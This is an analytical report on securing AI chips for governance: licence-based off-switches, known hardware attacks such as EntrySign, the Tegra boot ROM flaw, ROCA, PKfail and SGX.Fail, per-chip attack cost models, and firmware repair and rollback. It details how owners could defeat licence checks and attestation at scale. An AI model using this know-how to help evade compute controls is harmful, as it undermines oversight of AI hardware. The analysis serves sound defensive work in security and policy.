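The same attack yielded the credentials that identify the car to Tesla's servers. Tesla uses these credentials to grant or refuse services remotely. Tom's Hardware suggests that a car barred from Tesla's fast chargers after a serious crash might regain access with extracted credentials. The same method would work against a regulator that disables chips by refusing to serve certain device IDs, if a barred chip could pass as an approved one.

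Werling and colleagues conclude that using software to lock features gives people more reason to hack the hardware. If a $300 seat-heating feature can justify that work, a licence on an expensive AI chip will attract much better-funded attackers.

### Thousands of separate locks

A licence check in firmware is a single point of failure, because one successful physical attack on it can unlock the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 off-switch design is meant to avoid this weakness by spreading the check across thousands of small circuits, called *security blocks*. Each block needs a licence for its own random number and keeps its own allowance. When the allowance runs out, the block stops doing a small job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data.

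Computer security normally favours attackers, who need to succeed only once. Petrie wants to reverse this. An owner who disables one block gains nothing, because thousands of others will still make the chip's results wrong. The owner must defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The main attacker he plans for is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, trying to unlock chips in large numbers.

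A rough calculation shows how much repeating the attack would slow the owner down. Suppose a voltage fault makes a block accept a false licence once in 500 tries and each try takes three seconds, figures close to those for AMD's security processor. Unlocking one block would take 25 minutes on average, and unlocking half of 10,000 blocks one after another would take about 87 days. Petrie assumes each block needs two licences per day, so the first blocks would lock again long before the owner reached the last.

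That calculation treats the blocks as independent, but they share a power supply, so one dip in voltage could affect many at once. Petrie proposes having the blocks make their checks at random times, so that no single dip affects them all, and adding circuits to some blocks to detect such faults. Nobody has built the blocks and tested this.

A flaw in the block's design, by contrast, is present in every copy. If the circuit accepts a certain malformed signature, an owner who discovers this can send that signature to all 10,000 blocks, so the number of blocks gives no protection. The manufacturer cannot correct the flaw afterwards, because the block is a fixed circuit and not firmware.

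Petrie proposes mixing several designs in one chip. Some blocks could use different signature algorithms, and others could use shared secret keys or replace the random number with a counter. If four designs were each used in a quarter of the blocks, a flaw in one design would free only that quarter.

One of Petrie's variants uses no cryptography. The regulator and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and for each licence the block requests 50 of them at random. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most half the bits. An attacker who had recorded every revealed bit would know roughly 25 of the next 50. Petrie estimates that finding the rest would take 2²⁵, or 34 million, guesses. At one guess per second, that takes about a year.

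This estimate is too high if the block requests different bits after each wrong answer. The attacker then knows each requested bit half the time and guesses it correctly half of the remaining time, so the probability of getting it right is 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million, which reduces the average time to about 20 days. Since these licences last a month, an attacker could keep such a block unlocked. This is easy to fix by using 20,000 secret bits, which raises the average to about 500 years by the same calculation.

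Each design added to the mix makes the chip harder for an attacker to unlock but also more likely to lock by mistake. An attacker must defeat most of the blocks, while a lawful owner needs practically all of them to work. If one of the four designs wrongly rejected valid licences, a quarter of the blocks would stop and the chip would be useless. Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects chipmakers to manage the risk as they do for the many other standard circuits they include.

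The blocks also all trust whoever issues licences. Petrie wires the public keys permanently into the circuit, so attackers can't change them, but the regulator can't replace one either if the matching private key leaks. In the firmware scheme, an update could replace the key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen private key would unlock only one batch. With keys wired into the silicon, this would require changing the manufacturing masks between batches.

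### Stopping a chip without permission

A lawful owner is more likely to worry about the opposite failure, in which somebody stops a chip that should be running. The Caliptra project disclosed a small example in July 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026), three commands in version 2.1.0 of Caliptra's runtime firmware didn't check the memory addresses they received. A privileged attacker on the same machine could use them to put the core out of service. Further effects depend on how the integrator built Caliptra into the chip.

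The flaw has a severity score of 6.8, higher than the August flaw that lets a chip report firmware it isn't running, and far higher than the debug-unlock flaw, which scores 1.8. This order makes sense for a cloud company, whose business is to keep machines running. A regulator worried about evasion would rank the flaws differently, unless crashing the core also stopped the licence check and left the rest of the chip running.

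If the chip halts without the core, an intruder could interrupt somebody else's data centre. A restart would normally end the interruption, but under Petrie's firmware scheme each restart also discards the rest of a licence. If the chip records licences in fuses, an intruder who repeatedly forced it to restart could use up both the owner's stored licences and the spare fuses, leaving the chip unable to accept another licence. The design must limit how quickly a chip can use up licences.

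Stealing the regulator's key mainly lets a thief unlock chips. Neither of Petrie's designs has an "off" command, but the firmware scheme accepts only licences with a higher number than the last. A thief could sign a licence with the highest possible number and a tiny allowance, and any chip that accepted it would reject every genuine licence afterwards. The thief would have to get the licence to the chip, perhaps through the manufacturer's servers, which Petrie suggests might distribute licences. The firmware could prevent this attack by refusing large jumps in the number. The 2025 design avoids the problem because it ties each licence to a fresh random number.

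Destroying the key would be worse for owners than stealing it. If no copy survived, nobody could issue another licence, and every chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends holding the keys in special hardware and keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that an attacker could steal.

Requiring several signatures for a licence involves a similar choice, because each added signature makes theft harder but a shutdown easier. Suppose nine governments hold keys and a licence needs six signatures. A thief would have to steal six keys to unlock chips, but if four governments refused to sign or lost their keys, no chip could get a licence.

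An ordinary network failure could have the same effect as a lost key if it lasted long enough. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Owners with spare licences could keep using their chips through a longer failure, but those spares also weaken a regulator's ability to stop them.

### The dispute over kill switches

The possibility of unauthorised shutdown became a public dispute in the summer of 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In a passage quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US AI experts had claimed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The passage gives no technical evidence for the claim.

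NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says the company's GPUs have no kill switches and shouldn't have any, and lists where the GPUs are used, including in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer, argued that any built-in control with a single point of failure is a bad idea. He warned that hidden controls would create vulnerabilities and damage trust in American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. He compared hidden controls to the Clipper chip.

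The most direct reply came from supporters of the Chip Security Act. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* agrees with NVIDIA in opposing kill switches and argues that the bill forbids them. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This answers the charge that the Act would impose a kill switch, but the quoted words don't prohibit a company from building one.

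NVIDIA's objection applies more strongly to licensing, because every licensed chip would depend on the regulator's key, which is the kind of single point of failure Reber is concerned about. Petrie's thousands of blocks don't remove that dependence, because they only protect the regulator from the owner. Petrie also aims to keep the blocks from stopping lawful work or leaking data, but he leaves open who should decide which chips may run.

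The objection to secrecy is easier to answer, because a licensing scheme can be public and chip owners can know exactly when a chip will stop. NVIDIA openly announced its mining limiter, which was also a built-in restriction on hardware that customers had bought. But the limiter slowed only one kind of work and didn't let anyone stop a card remotely.

Clipper supports only part of Reber's case. The flaw Blaze demonstrated let users escape the government's control but gave outsiders no power over anyone's telephone. Critics also worried about who would guard the database of keys, and the same concern applies to a regulator that holds the key to every licensed AI chip.

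Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that one foreign government could disable, however well the hardware worked. Several researchers have proposed that a group of states share the authority to disable chips, but he finds that nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

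## When does one break reach every chip of a model?

An owner who unlocks one AI chip does a regulator little harm. The harm grows if the same method unlocks ten thousand chips. Whether the owner can do this depends on how much of the work they have to repeat for each chip.

Whether an attack is physical or software-based does not by itself determine how many chips it reaches. Petrie argues that a licensing scheme must above all resist attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, and he expects delicate hardware work to be hard to repeat on that scale. Some attacks need both physical and software access. TEE.fail, for example, requires a device fitted to the server's memory and control of its operating system, as Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

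### Four combinations of access and reach

| Combination | Work the owner must do on each chip | Example | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench work on each chip | Open the server and attack its hardware | Voltage faults on AMD's security processor | Labour, and chips ruined by mistake |
| Software run on each chip | Run a program that extracts that chip's own secret | The seed extraction on EPYC Milan | Very little, because a script can repeat it across a fleet |
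| One flaw or shared secret that opens all chips | Load the same forged file | EntrySign, described below | Very little, until the manufacturer fixes the flaw |
| One stolen key that verifiers accept everywhere | None, because the other machines need no genuine chip | TEE.fail, used against networks that accept any genuine processor | A register that ties each key to one chip |

Lab work on a single chip can also lead to an attack that needs no lab work. Buhren and Krachenfels used their voltage faults to extract a key that decrypts the firmware of AMD's Zen 3 servers, which let them study code AMD had kept hidden. Shen and Qin's software attack on the same generation needs a secret that all Milan processors share, so it may also start with lab work.

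Siemens made a similar mistake with its S7-1500 controllers, which run industrial machinery. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, every controller in the series holds the same cryptographic secrets. An attacker can take the security chip out of one controller and use it to produce altered firmware that the others accept as valid.

Where verifiers accept any genuine chip, a stolen device key can do as much damage as a shared key, even though each chip has its own. A regulator who hears that an attack takes a soldering iron and a day's work per chip should therefore also ask what the attacker gets from it. The damage is small if the attacker only unlocks one chip, but it may extend to every chip the regulator oversees if the attacker extracts a secret that works elsewhere.

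### A flawed signature check: EntrySign

In February 2025 Google disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors check patches to their microcode. Microcode is the set of instructions that control how a processor core carries out a program's commands. A processor should accept a patch only if AMD signed it. To verify this, it checks short digests of the patch and of the public key that comes with it.

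AMD computed those digests with CMAC, a function designed for parties who share a secret key. Only someone with the key can construct a second input that gives the same digest. Every processor needs the key to check a patch, and AMD put the same key in all of them.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that a key extracted from one processor is enough to compromise every other processor that uses it. An attacker might read the key with an electron microscope or infer it from the chip's power consumption. Google's researchers recovered the key from an old Zen 1 processor and recognised it as an example key from a NIST publication. AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. With the key, the researchers could create public keys that the processors accepted as AMD's.

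AMD lists six series of EPYC data-centre processors as affected but doesn't say how many units that covers. It added the newest generation, Zen 5, two months after first publishing the notice, so a regulator relying on the original list would have missed it.

The attacker needs administrator control of each server, which an owner already has, but doesn't need physical access. Microcode patches disappear when the power goes off, so the owner's script would have to load the forged patch at every start, which takes almost no effort.

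AMD said it had received no reports of real attacks, according to the server maker MiTAC's security notices page, *Security Center* (2025). That would reassure a cloud customer more than a regulator, because owners who attack their own servers don't report it.

The flaw affects AMD's confidential virtual machines, so on a server with NVIDIA GPUs it endangers the guarantees that depend on the main processor. A forged patch can work on every processor of a model at once. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that the full fix needs new start-up firmware from each server's maker, so the repair spreads more slowly than the attack.

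### An unpatchable boot ROM: NVIDIA Tegra

NVIDIA's Tegra processors run small devices, including the Nintendo Switch games console. In 2018 researchers revealed a flaw in the Tegra boot ROM's recovery mode, which lets a computer communicate with the chip over USB before any other software starts. The boot ROM copied as much data as the computer requested, without checking that it would fit. The excess could overwrite the processor's record of what to run next.

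This gave attackers control before the chip applied any of its restrictions. It also exposed the secrets in the chip's fuses, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). On an AI chip, a flaw like this could let attackers extract the device key as well as remove a usage limit.

Kate Temkin, one of the researchers who found the flaw, believed that every Switch then in existence had it. Minotti reported in *Nintendo Switch has sold nearly 18 million consoles, crushing 14 million target* that Nintendo had sold 17.79 million by March 31, 2018. Other products with Tegra chips were also at risk. Cisco used the Tegra X1 in some of its equipment and released an update that permanently turns off a feature the attack needs (Cisco, 2018).

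To exploit the Tegra flaw, an attacker needs physical access to each device's USB port and the ability to force a restart into recovery mode, according to NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018). But plugging in a cable is much easier than soldering wires to a circuit board. If each device took five minutes, one person working full time could compromise about 24,000 a year, so the flaw was a class break in practice.

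The flaw was also so obvious that several people discovered it independently, according to the hacking group fail0verflow, as reported in GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare*. Temkin had planned to wait until June to publish the details but released the full attack in April, after another group made the flaw public. Others could then use the attack without developing it themselves.

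NVIDIA could correct the flaw only in new chips, so the consoles already sold kept it. By July 2018, some consoles in shops had chips without the flaw, according to a Switch hacker quoted in Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018).

### Weak key generation: ROCA

Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, smartcards and the modules that protect keys in personal computers. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *ROCA* that many of these chips generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used signature and encryption method.

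An RSA private key depends on two large prime numbers that nobody else can guess. Infineon's software chose primes that followed a pattern, which left far fewer possibilities to search. An attacker can therefore calculate the private key from the public key alone, according to the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC. The attacker doesn't have to touch the device, run software on it or know where it is.

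The flaw affected chips made as early as 2012, according to the *Public disclosure* from the research group CRoCS. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys, and the true number could have been 100 to 1,000 times higher, according to Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions Of Keys Vulnerable*. The affected devices included 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The chips had passed two respected security certifications, FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, so a regulator can't treat such a certificate as proof that a chip generates its keys well.

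Even so, the attacker had to pay for computing to break each key. The researchers estimated in 2017 that calculating a 1,024-bit private key would cost $40 to $80, and a 2,048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. At the higher price, copying an AI chip's key would have cost about as much as buying another chip. An attack that needs no physical access can still be too expensive to repeat thousands of times.

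ROCA did not affect elliptic-curve cryptography, which many newer attestation keys use, including AMD's. But a fault in how a manufacturer generates elliptic-curve keys could also let attackers compute private keys from public ones. This would be unusually dangerous for a governance regime, because every attestation report comes with a certificate that contains the chip's public key. A regulator's register of chips would therefore give an attacker everything needed to impersonate them. A rival could use this to make another country's chips appear to break the rules.

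### A leaked signing key: PKfail

A leaked key can cause a class break even when the chip itself has no flaw. In July 2024 the security company Binarly disclosed PKfail, which affected Secure Boot on personal computers and servers. Whoever controls the Platform Key, the top key in Secure Boot, can decide which start-up software a computer accepts. Several manufacturers had shipped products with a test key from the firmware supplier AMI, even though it was labelled as not to be trusted. The private half of that key had leaked onto the internet.

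The leaked key affected hundreds of computer models. An attacker with administrator control of an affected computer could use the key to make it accept malicious start-up software, without touching the hardware. The signature checks worked as designed, so examining the chips would not have revealed the problem. A regulator who depends on signed firmware therefore needs to inspect how the manufacturer creates, stores and replaces its keys, including test keys.

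### What an attack costs per chip

A simple calculation shows how much reach matters. Its inputs are all illustrative, because nobody has published the cost of breaking an AI chip's root of trust.

Suppose a bench attack takes $2 million to develop. Each chip then takes $500 of labour, and there is a 5% chance of ruining a chip worth $30,000, which adds an average of $1,500. For an owner with 1,000 chips, the cost is:

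$2,000,000 ÷ 1,000 + $500 + $1,500 = $4,000 per chip

Suppose a class break takes $5 million to develop and nothing to repeat. For 100,000 chips, the cost is:

$5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $50 per chip

The class break is 80 times cheaper per chip, partly because its cost is spread over more chips. The next table compares the attacks for equal numbers of chips. Its last column assumes that an owner uses the bench attack to copy one chip's key, and that verifiers accept this key for any number of machines.

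| Chips or machines | Bench attack on each | Class break | One copied key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $22,000 | $50,000 | $20,020 |
| 1,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $2,002 |
| 10,000 | $2,200 | $500 | $200 |
| 100,000 | $2,020 | $50 | $20 |

With these inputs, the bench attack is cheaper than the class break only below 1,500 chips. It costs at least $2,000 per chip at any volume, because labour and ruined chips don't get cheaper with volume. The copied key is the cheapest option in every row, but it only lets the owner lie about machines, not unlock them. A regulator can block it with a register, which is much cheaper than redesigning a chip.

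### When bench work alone deters

Whether a cost of $4,000 per chip deters an owner depends on what the owner gains. If the attack turns a locked chip into one worth $30,000, it is very profitable. If the other inputs stayed the same, labour would have to rise from $500 to $26,500 per chip before an attack on 1,000 chips stopped being profitable.

Raising the risk that the attack ruins the chip works better. Suppose the attack destroyed half of the owner's 1,000 chips. The owner would spend $2 million on development and $500,000 on labour, and lose $15 million worth of chips. That comes to $35,000 for each of the 500 working chips left, more than a new one costs. The owner would break even at a failure rate of about 46%. This favours the sealed enclosure that Petrie and Aarne propose, which destroys the chip when someone tries to open it.

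The cost of developing an attack protects a regulator only against owners with few chips. An owner with 71 chips or fewer who had to develop the attack alone would spend more than $30,000 per chip. But this protection disappears as soon as someone publishes or sells the method, as Temkin did with the Tegra attack and Shen and Qin did with theirs. The cost then falls to $2,000 per chip, even for an owner with only five chips.

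Labor is an obstacle as well as money. If $500 per chip pays for five hours of skilled work, 10,000 chips take 50,000 hours, or about 25 person-years, and 100,000 chips take about 250 person-years. An owner can hire enough technicians to do this, but keeping them all quiet is harder.

O'Gara and colleagues adopt a classification with three kinds of attacker. The first spends little and is very keen not to be caught, the second spends heavily but still wants to stay hidden, and the third spends heavily and doesn't mind discovery. Bench work alone should deter the first. It may deter the second if the work leaves marks and inspectors look at the chips. It is unlikely to stop a government that has openly abandoned a treaty. Unlocking 100,000 chips at $2,020 each would cost $202 million, about a fifth of the $1 billion budget that Petrie assumes for the secret project his off-switch is meant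 to resist.

### Workshops that rebuild graphics cards

An existing business offers a test of the claim that bench work is hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Since late 2023, workshops in China have rebuilt NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming cards for AI work, reportedly by the thousand. They remove the GPU from its circuit board, solder it onto a new one, and often double the memory from 24 to 48 GB. They also fit a different cooler so several cards fit side by side in a server.

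This work is delicate because the GPU connects to the board through a dense grid of tiny solder joints, and too much heat can destroy the chip. The workshops still profit from it on cards that NVIDIA launched at $1,599. They couldn't if each card took thousands of dollars of labour or if a large share of the GPUs died. So $500 of labour and a 5% failure rate seem plausible for work of comparable difficulty, and may be too high.

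However, the workshops move a working GPU from one board to another without attacking the chip's security. It stays sealed in its package with its keys and fuses intact. Their success is mainly evidence that they could carry out attacks on the circuit board, such as connecting wires to the power supply for a voltage fault or replacing the memory that holds the firmware. Technicians who can transplant a GPU could certainly learn to attach those wires. Their success is much weaker evidence that they could open a chip's package and probe the circuits inside, which takes laboratory equipment and may destroy many chips.

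AI chips for data centres are also harder to work on than gaming cards. An H100 has its memory inside the package, and a mistake on one costs about 20 times as much as a mistake on an RTX 4090. A regulator should still assume that a determined smuggler could carry out board-level attacks on thousands of chips. Petrie's expectation is more reasonable for attacks inside the package. A designer relying on the difficulty of bench work should therefore make sure that attackers can't reach anything useful from the board.

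If an attack works only until the next restart, the owner might have to leave extra hardware in every server to repeat it, which would raise the cost per chip and give an inspector something to find. In the Tesla case, the researchers avoided most of this cost because the settings they changed survived an ordinary restart.

### What AI does to the cost of finding flaws

AI systems now find serious flaws in widely used software and can write working attacks. Nobody appears to have published figures for how this changes the cost of breaking a chip's root of trust. Under the cost model, AI would mostly reduce development cost and do little to reduce the cost of soldering or of replacing ruined chips.

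If AI cut the development cost of both attacks to a tenth, a class break on 100,000 chips would fall from $50 to $5 per chip, while a bench attack on 1,000 chips would fall only from $4,000 to $2,200 per chip. A class break would then be cheaper above 150 chips instead of 1,500, so smaller owners would have reason to look for one. AI may also reduce the development cost of class breaks more, because it can analyse firmware without equipment, whereas developing a bench attack still takes physical experiments. If a class break came to cost less to develop than a bench attack, it would be cheaper for any number of chips.

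AI makes it easier to turn a vague warning into a working attack. AMD acknowledged the firmware-loading flaw in Milan processors in 2021 but gave no technical details. Shen and Qin had to reconstruct the flaw by reverse-engineering the firmware, and they reported the first working attack in January 2026. A regulator shouldn't expect the next vague security notice to go over four years without a working attack.

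A fix can also give clues to a flaw, because comparing old and new firmware can show where the flaw was. In January 2025 the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy pointed out that ASUS had apparently released the EntrySign fix early and named the vulnerability on its website, almost two weeks before the planned announcement. Solar Designer records that people were already discussing how to extract such patches. Google withheld the full details for another month after its announcement to give users time to install the fix, but such a delay protects less when attackers can compare the firmware quickly.

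Manufacturers can use the same tools to search for flaws before they sell a chip. This helps most with firmware, which they can correct later. A boot ROM cannot be changed after production, so the manufacturer has to finish its search before production starts, using the AI available then. Attackers have the advantage because they can keep searching for as long as the chips are in use, with better AI each year.

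### What machine-checked proofs can and can't prevent

A manufacturer's best defense is to prove that the code has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of looking for them one at a time. In formal verification, engineers specify precisely what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that it does so for every permitted input. O'Gara and colleagues thought that fully verifying every component would probably be infeasible, but that it would be worthwhile to try for the most critical ones. AI has since made such proofs much easier to write. A boot ROM is a good candidate because it is short, everything else depends on it, and a mistake in it is permanent.

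A proof would probably have caught the Tegra flaw. The Tegra boot ROM wrote outside the memory set aside for it, and engineers routinely prove that programs never do this. The Caliptra flaw that let an attacker alter firmware after the check would have been harder to catch. A proof could have ruled it out only if the engineers had required the code that runs to be identical to the code that was checked, and had assumed that an attacker might control the neighbouring processor.

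EntrySign resulted from a wrong requirement. AMD could have proved that its processors calculated CMAC perfectly and still had the bug, because the job needed a different function. Similarly, a proof that Infineon's software always produced prime numbers would not have caught ROCA, because the numbers were prime. The engineers would also have had to prove that the primes were unpredictable. In PKfail, the code was correct but the key was public, so no proof about the code would have prevented it.

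Proofs that boot ROM code is correct assume that the hardware carries out each instruction as designed. A voltage fault can make the processor skip a step, so even a verified signature check can accept a forged signature. Hardware defences have to cover that case. A sound proof would still be valuable to a regulator, because it would remove many of the cheapest attacks, and a larger share of those left to owners would cost thousands of dollars per chip.

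## Can a flaw be repaired when the chip's owner does not want it repaired?

Proofs and audits won't find every flaw, so a regulator also needs a way to repair chips that are already in use. Most computer security relies on owners to install repairs, because a flaw puts the owners at risk. But an AI chip's owner may prefer to keep a flaw that weakens a governance guarantee.

The owner also has physical possession of the chip, and CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra says that "a physical adversary can trivially nullify any recovery or update capabilities". A regulator therefore can't force a repair on an unwilling owner. It can only refuse to accept the chip's reports, or to issue licences for it, until the owner installs the repair. That works only if a repair exists and the owner needs the regulator to accept the reports or issue the licences.

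### What a repair means at each layer

| Where the flaw is | What a repair involves | Can chips already sold have it? | Does it need the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's rules | Correct the checks or reference lists on the verifier's server | Yes | No |
| Updatable firmware | Install a corrected release and block the old one | Yes | Yes |
| Boot ROM | Make new chips with corrected code | Rarely | Yes, to replace the chip |
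| Fused secrets | Make new chips, or use spare fuses for a new key | Only if the designers left spare fuses | Yes |
| Fixed hardware, such as the memory encryption engine | Redesign the circuit | No | Yes, to replace the chip |

If a verifier skips a check, the regulator can correct it without involving the chip's owner, as long as the verifier runs on the regulator's own computers. A firmware flaw takes longer to fix, but chips already sold can still receive the fix. For example, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 of Caliptra's runtime firmware as correcting the flaw that let an MCU update skip verification.

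CVE-2026-11835, the Caliptra flaw that lets altered firmware report an approved digest, is in the boot ROM. The corrected ROM helps only integrators who have not yet manufactured their chips, and NVD's entry lists no workaround for chips already made. An integrator could still try to remove one of the conditions the attack needs. A corrected runtime version closes one possible way to take over the MCU's firmware, and an update might protect the unprotected memory if firmware sets its access rules. But the owner would have to install either update. The debug-unlock flaw is in both the ROM and the updatable firmware, according to the OpenCVE database's entry *CVE-2026-11836*, so a firmware update can remove only part of it.

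Some chips have a circuit for patching the ROM after manufacture. This helps to fix bugs but weakens the assurance that the same code runs at every start. The server maker Oxide found an undocumented circuit of this kind in an NXP chip (Oxide, 2021). Its patches disappeared at each reset, so attackers could not use them to defeat secure boot, but neither could those patches permanently repair a flaw in the start-up code.

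Spare fuses sometimes make another kind of repair possible. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning ECDSA Secure Boot Issue* (2026) describes a flaw in how several microcontrollers check one type of signature at start-up. Products already in use can switch to another type, but only if they still have a fuse block available for the new key's digest. Caliptra also uses fuses to deal with a manufacturer's key that has leaked. Each chip can recognise up to four public keys of one common type, and setting a fuse revokes one of them. Until someone sets that fuse, the chip will still accept firmware signed with the leaked key.

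A secret that someone has extracted from a chip's fuses is harder to replace. Caliptra's device key is "not renewable", but the chip has two spare slots that its owner can fill with new random data. The chip then derives a fresh key from the old secret and the new data, and a thief who has only the old secret can't calculate it. This protects a buyer from people who handled the chip earlier, but the owner could extract the new data by the same method as the old secret, so it doesn't protect a regulator from the owner.

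The problem is worse when the exposed secret is a shared one. In March 2026 a researcher extracted a root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. The key belongs to SGX (Software Guard Extensions), Intel's older system for isolating parts of a program. The security blog Unmitigated Risk calls this unpatchable because the key is in the fuses.

### Attacks that the manufacturers won't repair

Intel says no microcode update can fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits, so Chuang, Seto and colleagues expect in *Poster* that such attacks will remain possible for the foreseeable future. The remaining defences are to check where a processor is or, more strictly, to accept only listed processors known to be in a secure place. Neither would help a regulator much if the chip's owner controls the building that houses it.

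Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel restated this position in its notice about the Georgia Tech research, and AMD says it does not plan to provide mitigations. A regulator who relied on these processors to resist attacks by their owners would be relying on protection that neither company promises.

Asad and colleagues say that AMD deliberately excluded physical attacks from what its design protects against, but that it has begun to narrow this exclusion. Their example is the start-up memory check that AMD introduced after BadRAM. AMD made that repair in firmware, whereas fixing TEE.fail would need new silicon. A regulator could still require future chips to be protected against their owners before approving them.

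### The steps of a full recovery

Suppose the flaw is in updatable firmware, where the prospects are best. A full recovery has six steps:

1. The manufacturer fixes the firmware, gives the new release a higher security version and signs it.
2. Server makers test and package the release, if it has to travel with a server's start-up firmware.
3. The owner installs the release. This needs the owner's cooperation.
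4. The chip's rollback counter rises to the new security version. On some chips the owner has to do this separately.
5. The chip derives new keys, and the manufacturer or the chip's own boot ROM issues certificates for them. The owner has to pass these on to the verifier.
6. Verifiers reject reports from the old version. The owner can't prevent this.

Installing a fix and raising the counter are often separate actions. To revoke older versions on Intel's Gaudi AI accelerators, the operator has to switch on power to the fuses through the server's management controller and then run a command. NVIDIA's *Ratchet Constraints*, part of the documentation for its DRIVE car computers, allows a chip with an old counter to run newer software and only recommends updating the fuse. These computers also have a counter for NVIDIA's own firmware. NVIDIA sets this counter on the production line and says that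 software can't change it, so it presumably never rises on computers already sold.

Caliptra's design relies less on the owner. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, the MCU's boot ROM sets the fuse after Caliptra has authenticated a release with a higher security version. But the owner still has to deliver that release to the chip.

Honest owners also have reasons to keep the counter low. If a new release has a bug, an owner who has raised the counter can't return to the earlier release, and the Caliptra specification calls the ability to go back critical for the largest cloud companies. Counters can also run out. Caliptra requires room for at least 64 steps, which manufacturers are expected to use sparingly. At one step a month, 64 steps would last a little over five years.

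### Why an old release stays dangerous

Petrie points out that a chip accepts any signed release numbered at or above its counter, so a single vulnerable release can be exploited indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out.

Suppose release 4 has a flaw that disables the usage limit, and release 5 fixes it. A chip will still run release 4 until its counter reaches 5. If installing release 5 doesn't automatically raise the counter, an owner could install it, send the regulator a clean report and then reinstall release 4.

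To prevent this, the verifier has to check the counter as well as the running version. Caliptra puts both numbers in a certificate that the boot ROM signs, so a flaw confined to later firmware can't falsify them. The certificate also covers a fuse that turns off rollback protection, which some integrators use because they manage old releases another way.

A flawed release can also leave damage behind. Caliptra can change its firmware without a restart, and the new release inherits some data from the old one. Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative measurement of every release that has run since the chip powered on. A verifier can use it to distinguish a chip that went straight from release A to release C from one that ran the flawed release B in between. The measurement resets at each power-on, so it can't show what the owner ran before the most recent one.

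For new chips, the factory can raise the counter before sale. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests a legal requirement to update. If that isn't possible, the US government could require the update for a presumption of approval on future chip purchases, and the manufacturer could require it for warranty coverage. These incentives should work on established companies but would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty and doesn't ask for approval.

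### How long recovery took for Intel's SGX

*SoK*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, examined how Intel recovered from flaws in SGX, as part of the SGX.Fail project. On August 9, 2022, researchers disclosed flaws that could expose the secrets SGX protected. Intel had known about one of them since December 2021. Two months after the disclosure, affected machines still received Intel's highest attestation rating, "trusted".

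Intel had planned to complete the recovery by March 7, 2023, 210 days after the disclosure. After van Schaik and colleagues contacted the company, it moved the date to November 29, 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops.

SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that Intel may delay rejecting unrepaired machines to give manufacturers time to update them. On these machines, the repair had to be in place before the processor derived its attestation keys, which happens before the operating system starts. Intel therefore sent the repair to computer and motherboard makers, who included it in start-up firmware updates that owners usually install by hand.

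Van Schaik and colleagues collected these updates from six manufacturers and looked for the fixes to six SGX flaws. The median delay between a flaw's disclosure and the release of a fix was 25 days for HP, 125 days for Lenovo, and 52 days for the median manufacturer. These figures understate the delay because they exclude products that never received a fix and the time owners took to install one. Intel has since given operating systems a way to install such repairs and raise the security version on machines that use its newer attestation method.

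The delay exposed the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private with a master key held inside SGX on every participating computer. The researchers bought an affected server, joined the network as an ordinary participant and extracted the key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. On October 4, 2022, three days after the researchers began their disclosure, the developers stopped all new computers from joining. In November they began to readmit processor models without the flaw.

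An attacker who joined during the 56 days between August 9 and October 4 could extract the key at any time afterwards, because they already had a sealed copy. The developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered by then were potentially vulnerable. The developers could plan to change the key for future transactions, but they couldn't make the old ones private again. A chip regulator would have a similar problem with a flaw that exposes a fused secret. Rejecting the flawed firmware later would not help, because an owner who already had the secret could calculate the keys for the new release.

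CyberLink's program PowerDVD plays high-definition Blu-ray discs and uses SGX to protect the keys that decrypt them. CyberLink could not expect its customers to keep updating their start-up firmware, so it chose to let PowerDVD accept outdated machines with known flaws. The researchers extracted attestation keys from one such machine and used them to obtain the disc keys. Intel had released a repair, but PowerDVD did not require it, so an attacker could leave it uninstalled.

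### Choosing a deadline

Suppose a regulator oversees 100,000 chips, and 10,000 of them still run the old firmware on the day the regulator plans to reject it. Some of their owners are slow to update and others are exploiting the flaw, but the regulator can't tell which are which.

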